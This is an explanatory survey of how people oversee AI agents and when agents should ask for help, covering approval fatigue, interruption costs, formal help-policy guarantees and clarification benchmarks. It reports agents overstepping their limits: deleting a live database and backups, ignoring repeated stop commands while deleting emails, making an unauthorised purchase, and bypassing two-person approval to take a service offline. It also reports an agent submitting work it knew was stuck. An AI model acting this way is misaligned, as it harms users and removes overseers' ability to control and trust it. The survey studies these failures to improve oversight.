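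Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. Once the work has started, the main choice is how much the agent does between checks.

| | Approve each action | Watch and interrupt | Delegate and review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
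| Burden of one more question | Small, because the person is already responding | Moderate | Large, because the person is doing something else |
| Earliest correction | Before the action | During the work | After all the work |
| Likely reason for missing a mistake | Approving out of habit | Looking away, or reacting too late | The result looks finished |

A person who has to *approve each action* may stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by including one request with a clearly dangerous command in each session. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about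 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces most manual approvals with an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on approvals to catch mistakes.

Approvals are even less suited to catching a wrong guess about wishes. A request to run a command that groups sales by quarter looks harmless, even if the user wanted a different grouping. The automatic check wouldn't stop it either, because it screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so people seem to engage more when the choice is visible.

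*Watching and interrupting* requires continued attention, enough time to react and a reliable way to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 695 publicly documented incidents and found cases where each of these was missing. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another user saw an agent start to delete her email and repeatedly told it, from her phone, to stop. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

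In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous agents. Wang and colleagues warn that such counts describe the public record, not how often agents fail. A wrong choice of quarters leaves more time to intervene than a deletion does, but it is harder to see in a stream of commands. The manager can first spot it in the rough table at action 13.

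*Delegating and reviewing at the end* leaves only one chance to find mistakes, after all the dependent work is done. The finished report's charts and fluent summary also make the wrong quarters look deliberate.

More autonomy therefore makes a question more of a nuisance, which favours acting, but it also makes a timely correction less likely, which favours asking. If the manager notices 90% of mistakes while she is watching, then with the figures from the earlier example, acting first has an expected loss of 0.084, compared with 0.1 for asking, so the agent should act. If she instead delegates the job and leaves, the loss from asking doubles to 0.2. But she would then notice only half the mistakes, and redoing the finished report would be a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The expected loss from acting rises to 0.24, so the agent should ask.

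It would be even better for the agent to ask just before she leaves, while she can still answer easily. But the agent may not have looked at the sales records by then, so it may not have found what is unclear.

### What an interruption costs

The loss of 0.1 or 0.2 for a question covers more than the time it takes to answer. In Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* (2004), 16 people edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web while full-screen news items interrupted them. Annoyance was 56% higher when an item appeared in the middle of a step, such as typing a correction, than between steps. Participants also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when items appeared between steps. The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

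Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people to answer emails as a human resources manager while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Leaving out the time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20 minutes when interrupted and 23 when not. They made no more errors when interrupted, and their emails were only slightly shorter. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they also reported more frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues concluded that people make up for interruptions by working faster, which puts them under more strain. A developer who measured only time and errors would miss this strain.

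Questions about the same subject as the emails were as disruptive as unrelated ones. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000), by contrast, found that people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages than relevant ones, and longer to get back to work after them. A manager who has delegated her report is probably working on something else, so a question about the report would be unrelated to what she is doing.

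These were short laboratory tasks, and the interruptions did not benefit people, whereas a good question saves the manager from a wrong report. A draft can interrupt her too, although she can leave it unopened until she has a free moment. If she does, the agent has to wait for her correction or build on an unconfirmed guess.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some of the most detailed evidence on how much people leave to agents. It draws on complete sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 individual actions from the company's API, through which other businesses use its models. To protect privacy, the researchers had a Claude model classify the records and didn't read them themselves.

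People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

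That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. People who must approve each action can object by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and those who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up earlier. The figures also count only interruptions, so they don't show how many mistakes people let through.

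Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These figures don't show whether the stops were well timed, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the agent may have asked about things it could have looked up or asked after doing most of the work. To judge the timing, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the agent had asked earlier or continued without asking.

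In the API sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If these occurred at random, a 30-action task would have a 21% chance of containing at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent's rate. The classifier also judged each action without seeing the whole task, and couldn't always tell real work from tests.

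The data come from one company, and nearly half of the API actions were in software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but no such test will reveal that a sales report uses the wrong quarters.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, with more than twice as many for experts as for novices. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An agent could easily treat the choice of quarters as a decision about how to do the job and make it without asking the user.

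Experts were also better at rescuing sessions that had run into trouble. About 15% of these sessions ended in verified success for experts, compared with 4% for novices. Letting an agent act first is therefore riskier for a user who doesn't know the subject well.

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so the February approval figures reflect the earlier default.

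### Permission is different from preference

An agent can know exactly what its principal wants and still lack permission to do it. The manager may want the board to have the report by Friday without having authorised the agent to email the board. Or the agent may have permission to write anything in a folder but not know which quarters she wants in the report. A draft or a clarifying question can reduce uncertainty about her wishes, but it doesn't give the agent authority to act on them.

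The most common type of failure in the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied was an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated, which happened in 261 of them. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs nearby, but it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card.

Suppose he had been pleased with them. There is a strong argument that later acceptance still can't replace consent:

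- Consent gives a person the power to prevent something. Once the agent has acted, that power is gone.
- Refusal has become harder. Before the purchase he could simply say no, but afterwards he has to arrange a refund. He may accept the eggs only because returning them is too much trouble.
- He can't accept on behalf of others. If an agent gives a customer's address to a supplier, the manager's approval doesn't settle the matter for the customer.

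When deciding what counts as an error, Dokme and colleagues apply the rule that "a later request does not authorize an earlier action". Undoing an action doesn't authorise it either. Replit's agent had no permission to delete the live database, whether or not the data could be restored.

A defender of acting first can reply that this argument rules out much less than it seems to, because people can give *standing permission* for a whole class of steps in advance. The manager might tell the agent that it may create and edit files in one folder and choose the layout itself. Her consent then comes before the act, as the argument requires, and the agent can guess freely within those limits. Asking her to approve each file separately would add little protection if she approved nearly everything without reading it.

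The same reasoning can cover small repairs. Dokme and colleagues allow an agent to correct its own error without asking first, because the correction restores what the user had, but still require the agent to tell the user about the error.

Standing permission works only if it is narrow enough for the person to know what it covers. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given it standing permission to run programs such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything on the computer, including deleting files, so this permission is broader than it sounds. Permission limited to certain effects, such as "changes inside this folder that I can undo", would be much safer than permission to use a certain tool.

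An agent can also keep permissions after they are no longer needed, or receive permissions it was never meant to have. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. It bypassed the usual requirement that two people approve a change, deleted the environment it was working on, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

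For the quarterly report, the manager could let the agent create and edit files in one folder until she accepts the final version. The agent could then make a rough table, even one on the wrong quarters, and correct it without asking her each time. It would still need her permission to overwrite last year's report or send anything to the board, however sure it was that she would approve.

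## Policies for when a long-running agent asks for help

An agent on a long task repeatedly has to choose between asking and acting. It may not know which table in the sales database is current, then which quarters the manager wants, and finally who should get the report. A *help policy* is a rule for deciding at each step whether to proceed or consult a person. A developer can write the rule, as Horvitz did with LookOut's thresholds, or the agent can learn it.

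### Help with what is wanted and help with how to do it

A long-running agent may need help finding out what its manager wants or how to do it. Only the manager can tell it whether she wants fiscal quarters, but it may be able to find out how to log in to the archive from a colleague, a manual or an error message. The agent can also learn how to do many things by trying them, because failures such as a rejected login are obvious. A table of the wrong quarters produces no such error, so the agent learns nothing about her wishes from making one until she reacts.

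*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) describes a simulated robot that chooses when to ask for help and what kind to ask for. Its task might be to find a rice cooker in an unfamiliar house. At each step it can move, declare that it has finished, or request one of three things: a description of where it is, a better description of the goal, or an easier subgoal such as "find the statue in the hallway". Each request carries a fixed penalty, and the robot learns by trial and error which requests are worthwhile.

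In unfamiliar houses, the robot succeeded up to seven times as often with help as without it. It also did better than a robot that had perfect perception and a perfect description of the goal but couldn't ask for subgoals. Help with how to do a task can therefore be valuable even when the goal is clear. However, the simulated assistant was always available and had access to the robot's position, the goal and the best route.

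Two recent papers on language model agents make a similar distinction. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates an agent's confidence in its next action from its uncertainty about the request. An agent with a single confidence score can't tell whether to ask what the request means or look up how to carry it out.

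### When one mistake is enough

Early research on asking for help was about which action to take. Clouse (1996) studied learning programs that asked a trainer when their own estimates didn't clearly favour one action. A program like this won't ask when it is confident but wrong. That is tolerable if it can recover from the mistake and learn from it, but some mistakes can't be repaired.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. For example, the agent might maintain a company's live databases, where some commands may permanently destroy data. At each step, it sees a situation and either picks a command or asks its *mentor*, an experienced engineer who shows it which command to use.

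Let μ_t be the chance that the agent's choice at step t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

A small risk at each step adds up. If each step is 99.9% safe, the agent has a 97% chance of getting through a 30-step task without an error, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. A long-running agent therefore can't rely on a fixed low error rate per step.

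The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent never observes μ_t, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only by asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that reusing the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L × the distance between the two situations, where the constant L measures how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations differ.

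Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps as the job gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. Each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two commands is perfectly safe, but knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe command in any other section. The wrong command is slightly dangerous, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

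With 1,000 questions, the agent still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. Asking more questions doesn't help unless the agent asks at a constant rate, because the proof can always use more sections than the agent has questions.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Real work usually has more of a pattern than this. In their second main result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. For example, policies of the form "approve any refund below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy approves a large refund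 and rejects a smaller one.

With a finite VC dimension, the result also requires that situations don't cluster too tightly in places chosen to trick the agent. That requirement can be dropped if a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite, but even the refund policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension if the limit can be any number.

Under either condition, the agent can use this help policy:

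1. A standard learning method proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If no such situation lies within a distance ε, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning method keeps improving.

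In step 2, an earlier case has to match the action the agent wants to take as well as the situation. If the agent wants to delete a table, but the engineer archived the table in the most similar case, that case doesn't count in favour of deleting.

The policy works because the learning method limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each one adds. If an agent makes 50 mistakes and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most half a percent. For a longer job the agent uses a smaller ε, which reduces the risk each mistake adds faster than the number of mistakes grows. As the job gets longer, both the agent's *total* regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero.

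### Actions that change what happens next

In the first model, the researchers judge the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. This leaves out a common failure, where one bad action leads to a worse situation from then on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't tell which is which.

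Some older measures would count an agent as successful after it picked the wrong action, because it then does as well as anyone could in its position. The 2025 paper compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor, so the agent loses points at every step after the bad choice. The agent must do useful work as well as avoid disaster.

The proof has three stages. The first converts a learner that is shown the right action after every step into one that checks only at random steps. The second adds the familiarity check. The third shows that, under the same assumptions, any agent that reliably avoids catastrophe also gets almost as much reward as its mentor. If the total added risk over T steps is at most R, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R. For example, over 10,000 steps with a maximum reward of 1 per step, an R of 0.01 limits the shortfall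 to about 100 points, or 1% of the maximum total.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards while needing less and less help in an unknown, unbounded environment where some errors are permanent. But "less and less" can be slow. The share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

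| Steps | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 32% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 18% | 53% |
| 100,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 43% |

These show how strongly the policy depends on finding a compact description of what makes two situations alike, but they aren't predictions for a real agent. Plaut and colleagues say that giving the agent examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

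### What the guarantees mean for trial and correction

A correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed the only copy of a database. The guarantees therefore support asking before any unfamiliar action that may be irreversible, even if the agent is confident.

Plaut and colleagues' work doesn't support asking before every unfamiliar action. If an agent can undo a step completely, the step carries no risk of catastrophe and the agent could try it without asking. The help policy makes the agent ask anyway, because the agent in the model can't tell which steps are dangerous. A real agent often has some idea. It could test an unfamiliar command on a copy of the database, then ask the engineer only before running it on live data. It would ask fewer questions, but it would need to judge correctly what it can undo, and agents often get this wrong. Plaut and colleagues mention a related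 idea for future work, in which an agent learns caution from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning.

The guarantees fit poorly with unclear requests because they assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation and that the mentor always acts the same way in the same situation. But two managers may send identical requests, one wanting calendar quarters and the other fiscal quarters. The second request looks familiar to the agent, so it repeats what it did for the first manager without asking. The familiarity check protects against not knowing how to act, but the agent needs a belief about the principal's intent to notice that a familiar request has two meanings.

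Another demanding assumption is that the agent measures similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot look alike on an X-ray, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an agent that treats them as similar will wrongly apply the advice for one to the other.

The mentor must also be available and safe, because the agent learns to perform only about as well as the mentor does. People who approve an agent's commands often let dangerous ones through, as in Anthropic's test. But the engineer in the model has to supply a command himself, so he can't approve one out of habit.

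### Why language models learned to guess

Most research on when language models should ask for help is about what the user wants. According to *Overcoming RLHF* (2024), leading models tended to answer unclear requests directly or hedge when a few questions would have served the user better. One likely cause is that developers train models to produce the kind of reply people prefer when they compare possible replies to a message.

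Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that the annotators who rate replies for training usually judge only the next reply. A clarifying question doesn't answer the request, so a complete reply that assumes one meaning looks better. Zhang, Knox and Choi propose judging a question by what happens after the user replies to it.

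Suppose ten managers send the same request for a quarterly report, and seven want calendar quarters while three want fiscal ones. A model that immediately sends a calendar table satisfies seven of them, while one that first asks which they want and then builds the right table satisfies all ten, so training favours asking. If both approaches satisfy the same number of people, training favours answering directly.

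Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with short factual questions, using a model to simulate the users. Across three small language models, their method scored 4–5% higher than standard training on a measure of how well the final answers matched what different users expected. It also made decisions about whether to ask 3% more accurate.

The method's scoring ignores the value of a draft that the user can correct. A direct answer ends the conversation, so the calendar table scores seven out of ten even if the other three managers would have corrected it in one line. If the simulation included those corrections and all of them worked, the table would also score ten, and would be chosen over the question under the tie-breaking rule. Apart from that rule, there is no penalty for asking, so a question that helps one manager out of ten scores higher than a direct answer even though it delays the other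 nine.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use a more general reward. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average quality of the conversations that follow:

quality = success at the task − penalty for length + score for the user's experience

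The penalty covers text the user has to read or write. A language model scores the experience, including how interactive the conversation was. REVOIR makes a similar comparison while working with a user, whereas this method builds the comparison into the model during training.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with the original model, which they tested with and without a prompt to ask questions. The table shows results for the last version they trained.

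| | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the one the user had in mind | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per conversation about a document | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

Some of the prompted model's questions were unnecessary. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, training the model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

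A useful draft can earn credit under this reward because the simulated user can react to the draft and the model can then improve it. The amount of credit depends on three details of the simulation.

- *How often the simulated user notices mistakes.* The simulated user knows the goal and may spot errors that a busy manager would miss. The model would then learn to rely too much on corrections.
- *What counts as a burden.* A draft is longer than a question, so it has a larger penalty even if the manager can check it at a glance.
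- *What counts as a good experience.* A judge that values interactivity may give points for a question that adds nothing to the result.

The reward is also computed as if every reply were only text. A model trained this way learns when a draft paragraph is worth showing, but it doesn't learn from the simulation to treat sending an email differently from writing one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains agents that use tools to modify orders or book services. It rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable. Reliability matters because rewarding information gain alone can favour questions whose answers don't change what the agent does. The training improved task success with very few extra exchanges. It rewards only questions, so an agent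 that learned the same thing by showing a draft would not earn the reward.

### HiL-Bench

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents notice what they don't know and ask about it. They took 300 complete tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

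An agent can send questions to a simulated person. A language model checks each question against a list of the gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

The main score combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that it resolves. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

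Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has four gaps and an agent asks five questions, three of which resolve one gap each, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its score is 67%. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve 80% of the gaps scores below 15%.

The table shows results for three of the four models, all of which have newer versions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

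| | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
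| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent resolves each gap independently 61% of the time, it will resolve all four gaps in a task on only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39% on database queries. Recall is a fairer measure, but even by that measure the agents missed at least 39% of the gaps.

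GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude often detected gaps but didn't act on them. In 45% of one class of its failures on database queries, Claude detected that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An instruction to look harder for gaps might help GPT-5.4, but Claude needs a better rule for what to do after it finds one.

Agents also had to start working before they could ask good questions. When Claude could see only the description of a database task, and not the database itself, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asked all its questions before looking at the database would therefore miss most of the gaps.

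Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all rose on new tasks. Training on database queries also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about detecting gaps.

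The rewards imply a price for questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55. Asking is then worthwhile whenever

p × 0.55 > (1 − p) × 0.1

where p is the chance that the question targets a gap the agent hasn't found yet. The threshold is about 15%, so the model gains from asking even if five out of six questions are useless. A manager in a meeting would want a much higher threshold.

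### A separate detector of missing information

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) paired an agent that edits code with a second agent that follows its progress and looks for missing information. They tested the pair on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with details left out. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

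According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of the results in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the agent solved 54.8% of the tasks without asking questions and 70.4% with complete instructions, so the pair recovered almost all of the 15.6-point loss.

The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time, and solved 66% of those. It solved 76.9% of the remaining tasks, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that asked no questions. These figures imply that the agent that asked no questions solved only about 44% of the tasks on which the pair asked, so the detector seems to have asked mostly where the answers helped. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the tasks but asked nearly three times as many questions each time.

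The agents also differed in when they asked:

| Agent | When it asked |
|---|---|
| Standard agent that could ask | 97.6% of questions early in the task |
| Single agent told to watch for uncertainty | 43.9% late |
| Agent with a separate detector | 41.8% early, 43.4% in the middle |

Vaughan takes the late questions as a sign that the single agent noticed its uncertainty only after committing to an approach. That is plausible, but the agents chose when to ask, as they did in Gulati and colleagues' office sessions. The pair may have done better because it asked earlier, asked better questions, or had a second agent reviewing the work.

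The scores are also out of date. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that agents solved 97% of the original SWE-bench Verified tasks by September 2026. Trinh and colleagues avoided those tasks because leading models have memorised many of them. An agent that remembers the original solution can fill in missing details without asking, so the score for the agent that did not ask questions may be too high.

A later paper, *CONTRA* (2026), reports that the *Ask or Assume?* method often misses necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s method first looks broadly for possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. When allowed up to five questions per task, it had the best balance of precision and recall with all four models tested.

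Finding the right questions is hard even for a model that knows something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* found that models usually recognised that a problem was incomplete but underestimated how much was missing. Even when told the number of missing facts, the models struggled to identify which ones they needed. They usually did better when they spread their questions over several turns, which conflicts with the manager's interest in getting them all in one message.

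### Why current tests favour asking

Most of these tests make asking look better than it would be in an office. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), for example, the simulated user holds the full specification, so premise 2 is always true. In HiL-Bench every gap has exactly one correct answer, and the simulated person gives it at once, truthfully and in full. Real people may be away or undecided, or may leave out the important part, as the people playing the user in Ask2Decide often did.

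The choice of tasks adds to the bias. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and they rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. This selection is sensible for a test of asking, but it means the result can't show how often an agent should ask in ordinary work, where many gaps are harmless and many guesses are right.

Most importantly, these tests rarely let the user react to a draft. In one *ClarEval* example, the user asks for code to "organise" a list. The test passed a model that asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order, but failed one that wrote code to sort the list in ascending order and said so. The user could have replied "descending, please" to the second model with about the same effort as answering the first model's question.

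The same is true of the quick pit stops. An agent could reply, "There were 41 stops under 25 seconds. Tell me if you want a different limit." This reply does nothing irreversible, and the user can see the assumption and correct it in a few words. In HiL-Bench, it fails unless the agent's limit happens to match the hidden one.

Several tests from 2026 record more than whether the agent asked. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts agents into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests database queries, scores whether the result is right separately from whether the agent explicitly dealt with the ambiguity, which helps distinguish a lucky guess from an informed answer.

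*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents that manage software systems, using 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. The tasks vary in how clear the instruction is, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. An agent can succeed by acting safely, and the test separately records whether it acted on the wrong target or did more than it should have. Signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect on what the agents did. This is worrying for any help policy, because potential damage should be one of the main reasons to stop and ask.

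*Asuka-Bench* comes closest to testing the strategy of acting first. An agent builds a website from an incomplete request, a second agent tries out the site, and a simulated user turns the results into feedback for the next round. But the test may be biased in the opposite direction, because the feedback comes from prepared test cases and the simulated user therefore learns about mistakes that a real user might never notice.

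A fairer test would let an agent ask a question, state an assumption or show a draft on the same task. The simulated user would sometimes be slow or unsure, and would miss mistakes about as often as people did in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study. The score would subtract the time the user spent answering, reviewing and correcting from the value of the final result. Researchers could vary how often the user notices mistakes, or make one step irreversible, and see whether the agent asks more when it should.
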